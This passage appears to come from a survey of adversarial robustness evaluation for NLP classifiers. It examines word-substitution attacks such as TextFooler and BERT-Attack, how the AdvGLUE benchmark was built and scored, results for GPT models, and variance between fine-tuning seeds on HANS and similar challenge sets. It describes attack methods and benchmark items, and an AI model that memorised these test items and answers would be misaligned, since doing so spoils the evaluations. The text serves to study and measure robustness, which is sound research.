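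Changed labels explain part of this. On MNLI, three of the five attacks altered the true label of about 40% of items on average, and a fourth, BAE, altered more. On AG News, the attacks altered between 11% and 32% of labels, which fits the idea that edits are less likely to change a topic by accident than an entailment.

The detector explains much of the rest. If TextFooler altered 40% of GPT-2 XL's items, checking the labels alone would leave a success rate of between 55% and 60%, so detection accounts for the fall from there to 6%. Gupta and colleagues trained the detector, a BERT-base classifier, on real texts and TextFooler's altered versions of them, so it was prepared for TextFooler in particular. On MNLI it also caught 40% to 84% of the valid, damaging changes from the other attacks, except BAE's, which it mostly missed. It wrongly flagged 6.61% of real MNLI texts and 0.83% of real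 AG News texts. The 6% therefore measures GPT-2 XL and the detector together, and is weak evidence of how GPT-2 XL would do alone. An attack that also searched for changes the detector would miss might do better.

The recount has other weaknesses:

- It uses 100 sampled items per task. With about 100 attacked items, a rate of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%.
- GPT-4 decided whether each label had survived, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. One of the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand and could not assign a clear label to 35% of TextFooler's altered MNLI items. On the remaining items, GPT-4 agreed with that researcher 80% of the time.
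- Some of the changed labels may be ordinary disagreement about hard items. Li and colleagues' annotators matched the given label on only 90% of unaltered MNLI pairs.

*LBA* (2026) helps with the last problem by including a check on unaltered text. It tests attacks that see only the model's final answer, not its probabilities, and that may make very few queries. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, but judged that only 61% to 66% of the sentences that five such attacks had altered to fool BERT kept their label. The gap of 25 to 31 points is a better estimate of the harm done by the changes than the 34% to 39% of altered sentences judged to have lost their label. Changed labels are still a problem in attacks from 2026.

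### Comparing scores between papers

The AG News results show how little one can learn about BERT from a single accuracy under attack. The table's figures for Hauser and colleagues are calculated from their clean accuracy and attack success rates.

| Source | Attack and limits | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BERT-Attack | 94.2 | 10.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | 94.2 | 12.5 |
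| Hauser and colleagues | TextFooler, rerun | 94.6 | 14.2 |
| Hauser and colleagues | same limits, compared with the original text | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Hauser and colleagues | word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.9 | 94.6 | 87.5 |
| *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* | three attacks | 95.1 | 73.2 to 82.9 |

Clean accuracy varies by less than one percentage point, while accuracy under attack ranges from 10.6% to 87.5%. A new defence reported to score 80% is not necessarily better than a plain BERT that scored 12.5% elsewhere. In the 2026 comparison, the most damaging attack changed 12.3% of the words and used 218 queries per item on average, while the least damaging changed 7.7% and used 27.

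Robust accuracy scores have two main sources of error. A weak search or a small query budget misses damaging changes, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Loose limits allow changes that alter the correct answer, which makes the model look less robust than it is. Since papers rarely measure either effect, a reader can't correct one paper's score to match another's. Papers can even disagree about the limits of a single attack. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, while both Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues describe it as 0.5.

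Comparisons within one paper are safer if every model faces the same attack software, limits, starting items and maximum number of queries. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for example, compares its method with eleven other defences for BERT, all under TextFooler. Such a ranking may not hold for other attacks. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested a BERT model trained on TextFooler's altered sentences from SST-2. TextFooler succeeded 82.8% of the time against an ordinary BERT and 43.6% against the trained model, but five other attacks still succeeded against the trained model 65.8% to 81.8% of the time. A robustness claim based on one attack applies only to that attack and its limits, and the altered items need to be checked for whether their original labels still hold before successful attacks can be counted as model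 errors.

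## Adversarial GLUE: a perturbed copy of the benchmark

A fixed set of altered items avoids the problem of attacks that use different limits, because every model is tested on the same items. Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is such a set, with 4,978 test items covering five of GLUE's nine tasks. BERT-large averaged 85.76 on the ordinary versions of those tasks and 33.68 on AdvGLUE. Part of that 52-point drop comes from how the items were chosen.

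### Five tasks and 14 methods

Wang and colleagues used SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. They left out CoLA because there is no well-defined automatic attack on it, and WNLI because it has too little data. Models train on the ordinary GLUE training sets, so one round of fine-tuning gives both a clean and a robust score.

Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development sets, whose labels are public. They took all of SST-2 and RTE, sampled 1,000 items from each of the larger sets, and altered the items with ten methods. Five methods change words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack swap them, TextBugger inserts typos, SememePSO takes substitutes from a knowledge base, and CompAttack combines all of these. Three methods rewrite whole sentences, two with neural networks and one with 23 templates. The other two add distracting text, such as a random web link or "and true is true".

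The other four methods are CheckList, the numerical part of the stress tests, ANLI and adversarial SQuAD. They supply 747 new items, or 15% of the test set, that people wrote or built from templates. These items have no GLUE original, so AdvGLUE is not purely a perturbed copy of GLUE.

### How 90% of the candidates dropped out

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks against three surrogate models trained on GLUE: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. Each candidate example then had to pass four checks.

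1. **Transfer.** A change that fooled one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
2. **Size.** A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. Among rewritten sentences, only those most similar to the original stayed in.
3. **Agreement.** Five crowdworkers labelled the item, and at least four had to agree.
4. **Same label.** The majority's answer had to match the original one.

The workers first had to get at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples right. Of the 100 who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

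The table gives the percentage of candidates that each check removed, averaged over the five word-level attacks.

| Task | Transfer | Size | Agreement | Same label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

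The paper's breakdown doesn't support its abstract's claim that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Between 77% and 85% of the word-level candidates were filtered out before any person saw them, most of them because they failed to fool all three surrogates or changed too many words. A synonym that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid change. A better measure of label validity is the share of candidates that annotators rejected among those they saw, which ranges from 53% on SST-2 to 71% on MNLI. These rates are still high, and they fit the doubts about automatic attacks in the previous section.

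The checks sharply reduced the attacks' success rates. TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.4% of the SST-2 sentences they had classified correctly, but the rate fell to 9.0% when only usable items were counted. No method reached 11% on any task after the checks. TextBugger's typos survived the checks best on most tasks, so typos form the largest group of word-level items.

Even so, some of the surviving examples are odd. In one QQP question, SememePSO replaced "influenced" with "infected", so the question became which strangers have infected your life the most. It is still labelled as having the same meaning as a question about influence.

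Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished items, depending on the task. They calculated it by comparing the label of one randomly chosen annotator out of five with the majority label. Since at least four of the five had to agree on every item, the expected result can't be below 80%. This makes it a much weaker baseline than Nangia and Bowman's estimate for GLUE, which came from people whose answers played no part in selecting the items.

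### Scores of six fine-tuned models

The next table covers the six models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way. They also tested four versions with special training, which are covered in the section on training for robustness. T5 is a model that generates text, and ALBERT is a BERT variant whose layers share their weights. The task columns show AdvGLUE scores. The MNLI score is the mean of its two test sets, and the QQP score is the mean of accuracy and F1.

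| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Drop | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 | 33.0 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 | 58.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 49.5 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 | 60.6 | 43.7 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
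| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 44.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 78.9 | 57.9 | 54.2 |

Here, "GLUE average" is the mean development-set score on the same five tasks, not the official GLUE score, although the paper's introduction refers to accuracy on the GLUE leaderboard. BERT-large's official GLUE score is 80.5, but its official test scores on these five tasks average 84.9. Most of the difference between the paper's average and the official score therefore comes from leaving out the other four tasks, especially CoLA and WNLI. The clean average also covers the entire development sets, not just the original versions of the AdvGLUE items, so the drop doesn't compare the same items before and after perturbation.

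Based on the label counts, a program that ignores the text and always gives each task's most common answer would score about 58 on SST-2, 38 on MNLI, 59 on RTE, 59 on QNLI and 35 on QQP, an average of about 50. RoBERTa-large's average is about the same, and BERT-large's is 16 points lower.

### What ELECTRA's 41.69 hides

ELECTRA-large has the highest clean average of the six and the second-lowest robust one. Its AdvGLUE score is the mean of five task scores that have little in common:

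(58.59 + 17.42 + 23.03 + 57.54 + 51.89) / 5 = 41.69

None of ELECTRA's task scores is within ten points of its mean. It gets about 59% of the altered film-review sentences right but only about 17% of the altered MNLI pairs, where random guessing would get 33%.

ELECTRA leads RoBERTa-large by 1.7 points on GLUE but trails it by 8.5 on AdvGLUE. The AdvGLUE deficit comes from MNLI and RTE, the two tasks that test whether one text entails another, where ELECTRA trails by 28 and 22 points. On the adversarial versions of the other tasks, the two models are level on SST-2, and ELECTRA is ahead by five points on QNLI and two on QQP. Its clean scores do not reveal the weakness on entailment, because it beats RoBERTa on the ordinary MNLI and RTE items.

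ELECTRA's lead over RoBERTa on clean GLUE is probably slightly overstated because their averages score QQP differently. RoBERTa's average uses the mean of accuracy and the lower F1 score, while ELECTRA's uses a single figure, probably accuracy. If so, using accuracy for both cuts the lead from 1.7 points to about 1.5, which does not change the reversal.

ELECTRA's poor scores on these two tasks are harder to explain. The surrogates were BERT and RoBERTa models, so the items were not chosen to fool ELECTRA, and 17% on a three-way task is strange for a model that gets 91% of the originals right. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the items expose weaknesses that different models share. The published scores are also consistent with an evaluation error, such as labels in the wrong order. ELECTRA does well on differently sourced data, as the comparisons across many models will show, which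 is another reason not to judge it by this result alone.

The five models other than ELECTRA rank in almost the same order on both tests, with T5 and RoBERTa trading places.

### BERT by type of perturbation

Wang and colleagues also break the scores down by type of item. Each score below is the mean over the tasks that contain that type. DeBERTa-large, the best of the six models, is included for comparison.

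| Type of item | Example | Test items | BERT-large | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "huge" → "hu ge" | 933 | 31.96 | 74.87 |
| Similar words by word vector | "chest" → "torso" | 431 | 42.02 | 65.07 |
| Words that fit the context | "less funny" → "smaller funny" | 324 | 45.18 | 68.02 |
| Words from a knowledge base | "influenced" → "infected" | 496 | 45.86 | 65.30 |
| Combined word changes | "bubble" → "bybble" | 362 | 33.85 | 62.54 |
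| Rewritten sentences | "has" → "had" | 672 | 44.86 | 57.41 |
| Distractions | "and true is true" | 1,013 | 24.16 | 47.22 |
| CheckList | a past opinion set against a present one | 303 | 16.33 | 45.08 |
| Stress test | comparing hours worked | 194 | 23.20 | 52.06 |
| ANLI | a model on *Vogue Italia* "lives in Italy" | 193 | 13.47 | 22.80 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | "Super Bowl" and "Champ Bowl" | 57 | 10.53 | 54.39 |

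BERT does worst on the handwritten items, where all its scores are below 24%, and on distractions. Among the changes to words, typos and combined changes lower its accuracy about ten points more than synonym swaps do. This may be partly because BERT splits unfamiliar spellings into fragments, but the other models also split words into fragments, and DeBERTa does better on typos than on anything else.

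The gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the type of adversarial example. DeBERTa leads by 43 points on typos and nine on ANLI, compared with 27 on the overall averages.

Scores for the smallest groups are rough, with a standard error of about 2.5 points for BERT on ANLI and over six points for DeBERTa on adversarial SQuAD.

### Items kept because models failed them

The surrogates would score zero on the items that passed the transfer check, as BERT did on ANLI's first round. The BERT-large in the tables was fine-tuned in a separate run from the surrogate, with much the same training but a different random seed, and it gets between 32% and 46% right on the word-level and rewritten-sentence types. Some of the failures in AdvGLUE are therefore specific to particular fine-tuning runs rather than common to BERT in general.

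Selection also explains why scores fall below chance. On a two-way task, selection would not push a model below 50% if its errors were unrelated to the surrogates' errors. But BERT-large shares its pretraining with one surrogate and makes many of the same mistakes, so it will get most items wrong on a test made up of items that similar models got wrong. Wang and colleagues note that BERT does worse than random guessing on every AdvGLUE task. This does not show that guessing would beat BERT on altered text in general.

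The TextFooler figures for SST-2 show how far such a score can be from a failure rate. Of every 100 sentences that the surrogates had classified correctly, about nine produced an altered version that passed all the checks. If a new model gets five of those nine wrong, its accuracy on the altered items is 44%. If someone replaced only those nine sentences, the model would lose five sentences in 100. Neither number is an error rate for ordinary writing. The second also underestimates what a determined attacker could do, because the transfer check threw out valid changes that would have fooled only this model.

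Wang and colleagues write that the distraction and handwritten items needed none of these checks because their labels were already safe. If so, a third of the test set did not go through the selection. That is hard to believe, since BERT scored 24% on the distraction items, while Nie and colleagues' BERT still scored 61.6% on MNLI pairs with "and true is true" added. The distraction examples that Wang and colleagues print all fooled the three surrogates, so some selection probably happened here as well.

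Selecting test items can lower scores sharply without any change to the text. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) partly trained an "adversary" model, used its internal vectors to train many simple classifiers, and removed the test items that most of those classifiers got right. They repeated this until few items were left to remove, then tested 18 fully fine-tuned models on the rest. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI development set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with a strong DeBERTa adversary. This drop was about as large as the one on AdvGLUE.

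They also found that when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in the ranking in almost every case and never rose. Rankings also changed a good deal with the choice of adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Stronger adversaries left behind more of the items that human annotators had disagreed about. AdvGLUE is better protected against this problem because at least four of the five annotators on each item had to agree.

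Wang and colleagues knew of the objection, which Bowman and Dahl had raised in general terms, and they argue that careful curation answers it. Their evidence is that ELECTRA, which wasn't a surrogate, scored lower than RoBERTa, which was. This shows that the items are hard for more than just the models that helped choose them. But it is one case based on two tasks, and T5 is evidence against their argument. T5 scores a point lower than RoBERTa on clean GLUE but almost seven points higher on AdvGLUE, as one would expect if the selection put RoBERTa at an extra disadvantage. ALBERT and DeBERTa, the other two models from outside the surrogate families, also beat RoBERTa on AdvGLUE by nine points or more, though they were slightly better on clean text too.

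Wang and colleagues recommend AdvGLUE as a supplement to GLUE and suggest reporting both scores. How the examples were selected matters less for that purpose, as long as readers don't take the difference between the scores as the share of inputs a model would fail on in use, and any ranking makes some allowance for BERT and RoBERTa.

### Later scores on AdvGLUE

The AdvGLUE leaderboard has only two fine-tuned models submitted after the original paper: CreAT, which scored 62.49 in March 2022, and an unnamed system, which scored 65.45 in July 2022. The second score is 4.6 points above DeBERTa-large's.

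Most of the newer results come from large generative models, which answer from a written instruction without fine-tuning on GLUE. Early evaluations of these models used little data. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used the development set, which has only 78 QQP items, because the test labels were still hidden. At 50% accuracy, a sample of 78 has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

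*DecodingTrust* (2023) reports scores for the full test set. It tried three instructions per model, and the table shows each GPT model's best result on AdvGLUE. For the GPT models, the clean column covers GLUE items that correspond to the test set.

| Model | Clean | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best leaderboard entry | 92.66 | 65.77 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.14 | 67.37 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 88.32 | 78.41 | 9.9 |

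These averages count MNLI's two test sets as separate tasks and use only accuracy for QQP, so the best entry gets 65.77 here and 65.45 on the leaderboard. Both GPT models score lower than the fine-tuned system on clean items but higher on the altered ones in AdvGLUE, where GPT-4 leads by about 13 points and GPT-3.5 by less than two. Adding a warning to the instruction that someone might have tampered with the text made little difference to GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's.

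This comparison favours the GPT models because the items were selected for fooling BERT and RoBERTa. *DecodingTrust* checks this by running the same five word-level attacks against three open generative models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, to create AdvGLUE++. With the first of its three instructions, GPT-4 scored 78.18 on AdvGLUE but 55.64 on the items aimed at Alpaca, 58.99 on Vicuna's and 63.34 on StableVicuna's. GPT-3.5 fell as low as 49.23. Some of the drop may come from perturbations that changed the correct labels, because the description of how AdvGLUE++ was made mentions no annotators. Still, GPT-4's fall of 15 to 23 points suggests that much of its apparent robustness came from being unlike the models that the original items targeted.

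The most recent scores are from August 2026. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 generative models and combined 576 AdvGLUE items with 38,054 from AdvGLUE++ into one "adversarial robustness" score.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 |
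| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 |

The Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude models are small, cheap versions, so the table doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 perform. The equally weighted average of GPT-4's 2023 results on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ is about 69, in the middle of this range. The comparison is rough because the items, instructions and averaging differ, but it doesn't suggest that newer small models have solved these tests.

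In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9, and a version retrained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. Random guessing would score between 40 and 50 on these tasks, which suggests that the retrained model rarely gave an answer in a form the scoring could use. It also scored far below guessing, at 10.0, on a separate test of sentiment in unusual styles. Deniz and colleagues instead attribute the drop to a training method that makes the model's predictions brittle, which seems less likely. Clean scores on the original GLUE items would help settle the question.

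The AdvGLUE team released the test set with its labels, along with the original GLUE items, in January 2024, so any model trained on web text since then could also have learned the answers.

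## The same training repeated

Fine-tuning the same BERT on the same data a second time barely changes its clean accuracy but can shift its accuracy on parts of a challenge set by tens of percentage points. Many published challenge-set scores come from a single run, so each may be partly luck.

### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes over the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classification layer that fine-tuning adds. The researchers tested all 100 models on MNLI's matched development set, which they had not used in training, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written from templates to detect models that infer entailment from shared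 words.

On MNLI, the worst run scored 83.6% and the best 84.8%. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs that test the lexical overlap heuristic and have "non-entailment" as the correct label.

| Construction | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
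| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
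| All five | | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |

Accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. HANS has 1,000 pairs per construction, so the choice of test pairs could change a score by only a point or two. The rest of the spread reflects real differences between the models.

The runs agreed more on the rest of HANS. On the other non-entailment pairs, they scored 1% to 14% for the subsequence heuristic and 3% to 24% for the constituent heuristic. On the entailment pairs, every run scored at least 93% for each heuristic. The pairs in the table make up a sixth of HANS, so a rise from 5% to 55% on them adds only about eight points to the overall score.

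The paper that introduced HANS tested a single BERT, which scored 16% on the pairs in the table and 0% on the swaps. Both figures are within the range of the 100 runs, but the average run did better, and a lucky run would have made BERT look far less dependent on word overlap. The paper's main conclusion still holds, because the average run scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Agreement on individual MNLI items

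The 100 runs gave mostly the same answers to individual MNLI items. Of the 9,815 items in the matched development set, all the runs got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. They split on the other 2,763, or 28%. A run with 84% accuracy gets about 8,245 items right, including about 1,720 (62%) of the split items. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1% of all items. Comparing two runs item by item on MNLI would therefore do little to reveal that one fails every subject-object swap and the other handles most of them.

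Some of the 526 items that every run missed may have wrong labels. In one, the second sentence attributes a figure to a report that the first sentence never mentions, yet the label is "entailment". Other items require counting or world knowledge. In some, the two sentences share many words but the first does not entail the second, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence that the models rely on word overlap.

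Results on small tasks can be unstable even on clean data. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Pairs of runs agreed on 98.1% of SST-2 answers and 96.8% of QNLI answers. RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, appears in both benchmarks. Average accuracy was 84.0 on the GLUE version but 69.6 on the SuperGLUE version, where the standard deviation was 18.2. Three runs near 84.5 and two near 47 would produce about that mean and spread, so two runs probably failed to learn the task.

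Not all of their agreement figures can be right, though. For MRPC they report 90.3% accuracy, but also that two runs were both right on only 52.3% of items. Two runs that accurate must both be right on more than 80% of items.

### Why equally accurate runs differ

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from local minima. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps that lower the training error, and it can stop at any of many points where no small step lowers it further. A model that uses word overlap and one that uses grammar fit MNLI's training data almost equally well, because only 261 of its 392,702 pairs contradict the overlap shortcut. Chance differences between runs, such as the order of the training examples, could then decide where a run ends up.

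Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this in the same 100 models. They took the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two models and built a series of models in between:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

They then measured each in-between model's loss on MNLI, the error that training tries to reduce. A rise in loss along the way means a barrier separates the two models. They found barriers between runs that did well on the HANS pairs in the table and runs that did badly, but little or no barrier between two runs of the same kind.

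Next, they sorted all the runs into two groups by the barriers between them, using only MNLI data. The grouping predicted accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs. Runs in the larger group did better, while runs in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. But runs that did well on the non-entailment pairs for the constituent heuristic tended to be in the smaller group.

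Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among BERT models fine-tuned on QQP, and a model's group predicted its accuracy on PAWS-QQP. With longer training, shortcut-using models near the boundary moved towards the better group, but those deep inside the shortcut group became more firmly part of it. The average challenge score can therefore rise with longer training while some runs keep relying on the shortcut.

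### Spread on other challenge sets

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tested whether HANS is a special case. They fine-tuned eight models with ten seeds each on SNLI and MNLI combined, and did the same with BERT-base and one other model on SQuAD. Scores on small test sets are noisier, so they adjusted each standard deviation (SD) for size:

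adjusted deviation = SD(test) / SD(standard) × √(size(test) / size(standard))

Here "standard" means MNLI's matched development set or, for question answering, SQuAD's development set. If a model's results on different items were independent, the standard deviation would shrink with the square root of the number of items, and a test as stable per item as the standard set would have a value of 1. For BERT-base on HANS, the formula gives 1.51 / 0.24 × √(30,000 / 9,815), or about 11.

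| Test | Items | BERT-base mean | Standard deviation | Adjusted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 84.72 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 62.31 | 1.51 | 10.95 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 39.02 | 3.76 | 13.65 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 10,570 | 87.16 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AddSent (F1) | 3,560 | 63.70 | 0.57 | 2.61 |
| AddOneSent (F1) | 1,787 | 72.33 | 0.48 | 1.58 |

Larger models were not more consistent across training runs. BERT-large had an adjusted deviation of 18.5 on HANS and 21.9 on the numerical stress test. RoBERTa-large had the highest value of all, 27.4, on the numerical stress test.

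### Why template-built sets swing more

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy is the mean of the Cᵢ over N items, so its variance across runs is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of items, divided by N²:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

An item's covariance with itself is its variance, and the sum counts every pair of different items twice. This gives:

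Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term comes from individual test items that change between right and wrong from run to run, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from items that change together.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and half the runs get any given item right. Each item has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the first term is 1,000 × 0.25 / 1,000² = 0.00025. If the items change independently, the second term is zero, and the standard deviation of accuracy is √0.00025, or about 1.6 percentage points.

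Now suppose the 1,000 items come from ten templates, and a run gets either all or none of a template's 100 items right. Two items from the same template are both right in half the runs, so their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. There are 10 × (100 × 99 / 2) = 49,500 such pairs, so the second term is 2 × 49,500 × 0.25 / 1,000² = 0.02475. The total variance is 0.025, and the standard deviation is 15.8 points, the same as for a test of ten independent items. Generating more items from the same templates would not reduce the standard deviation.

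The next table shows Zhou and colleagues' figures for BERT-base. It gives the square root of each term, in points, and ignores the sign of the covariance.

| Test | Total | From single items | From covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| SQuAD | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| AddSent | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
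| AddOneSent | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The variance of individual items accounts for more than half of the variance in accuracy between runs on MNLI, but less than 1% on HANS and the numerical stress test. On SQuAD, the total variance is smaller than the individual-item part, so the covariance between items must be slightly negative, meaning that runs that missed some questions tended to make up for them on others.

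AddSent is in between, because its items use real SQuAD paragraphs and so are more varied than HANS's, but it often has several versions of the same question. In the pair of items with the highest covariance, the paragraph and question are identical and the added sentences differ by only a few words. The covariance was 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, so five runs must have got both items right and the other five both wrong.

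The best evidence that templates cause the swings comes from EQUATE, a set of quantitative reasoning tests. BERT-base's adjusted deviation was 1.03 on the part with real-world text and 13.17 on the synthetic part.

Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the covariance and the single-item term along with the mean. A large covariance suggests that the model treats many items alike, and the single-item term shows how steady its individual answers are. In the longer term, they want challenge sets with more varied sentences.

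### Repeating the pretraining

All these experiments reused published pretrained models. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if someone repeated the pretraining too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated it for BERT-large in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models can still behave differently outside that domain.

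In one study, BERT-large was pretrained five times and each result was fine-tuned on MNLI with 20 seeds, giving 100 models that scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 1 would mean that the two tests rank the models identically and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. Models from different pretraining runs also differed substantially on several stress tests, so a weakness in one public BERT checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) may not be a weakness of BERT's design.

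Clean scores can also depend on the pretraining run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times on every GLUE task they used. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them on QQP and trailed all of them on SQuAD. Sellam and colleagues think both chance and small differences in training could explain this.

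Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, which took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips for each model. Sellam and colleagues therefore released all 25 models, with a statistical method for using them. The method samples the pretraining seeds and the test items separately, at random and with replacement, then recalculates the average score. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval that accounts for variation between pretraining runs as well as the choice of test items. The usual interval, calculated by resampling only the test items, describes a single checkpoint.

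### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers usually save several checkpoints during fine-tuning and keep the one with the best score on the standard development set. This selects a robust model only if clean and robust accuracy rise together during training. Zhou and colleagues saved 117 checkpoints per run and calculated the rank correlation between test scores across each run's checkpoints. MNLI and SNLI scores had correlations above 0.95, but standard and challenge scores were often weakly correlated, especially for the numerical stress test and the one that adds "and true is true". Accuracy on the numerical stress test could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next while MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve.

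They also split each challenge set, using 80% to choose the checkpoint and the remaining 20% to test it. Compared with choosing by MNLI accuracy, this raised BERT-base's average from 61.6 to 64.3 on HANS and from 41.1 to 48.2 on the numerical stress test. The standard deviation between seeds hardly changed on HANS (1.57 to 1.51), fell only from 3.49 to 2.64 on the numerical test, and rose from 0.88 to 2.70 on the "and true is true" test. Choosing checkpoints this way therefore raises the average but doesn't remove the differences between runs. The score also no longer shows how the model handles an unfamiliar test, because the checkpoint was chosen using similar items.

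Choosing a fine-tuned model by its accuracy on one challenge set may not improve accuracy on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of generative models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of MNLI or SNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven other inference datasets. They removed the part of each score that clean accuracy predicted, then correlated the remainders. The adjusted scores on two challenge sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and neither model size nor training dataset explained the differences.

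Boglioni and colleagues also give results for the checkpoints with the best clean accuracy. Three runs of the largest OPT model, trained on 128 SNLI examples, averaged 96.1 on SNLI (standard deviation 0.1) and 58.8 on HANS (standard deviation 5.6). Clean accuracy was not always so steady with this little data. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 87.4 on MNLI (standard deviation 12).

The same problem occurs in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with six seeds. The error rate varied by 0.04 points on new recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run with the lowest error on the first test had the highest on the second. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed on most of their measures but did not remove it.

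Clean accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose between runs of the same recipe, though it can rule out a run that failed to learn the task. It varies by only 1.2 points across McCoy and colleagues' models. Two runs give different answers on about 680 MNLI items, so chance could easily produce a half-point gap between equally good models. Clean data may be useful in other ways, since Juneja and colleagues separated the two kinds of model using only MNLI, but their method compares many runs and can't assess one run alone.

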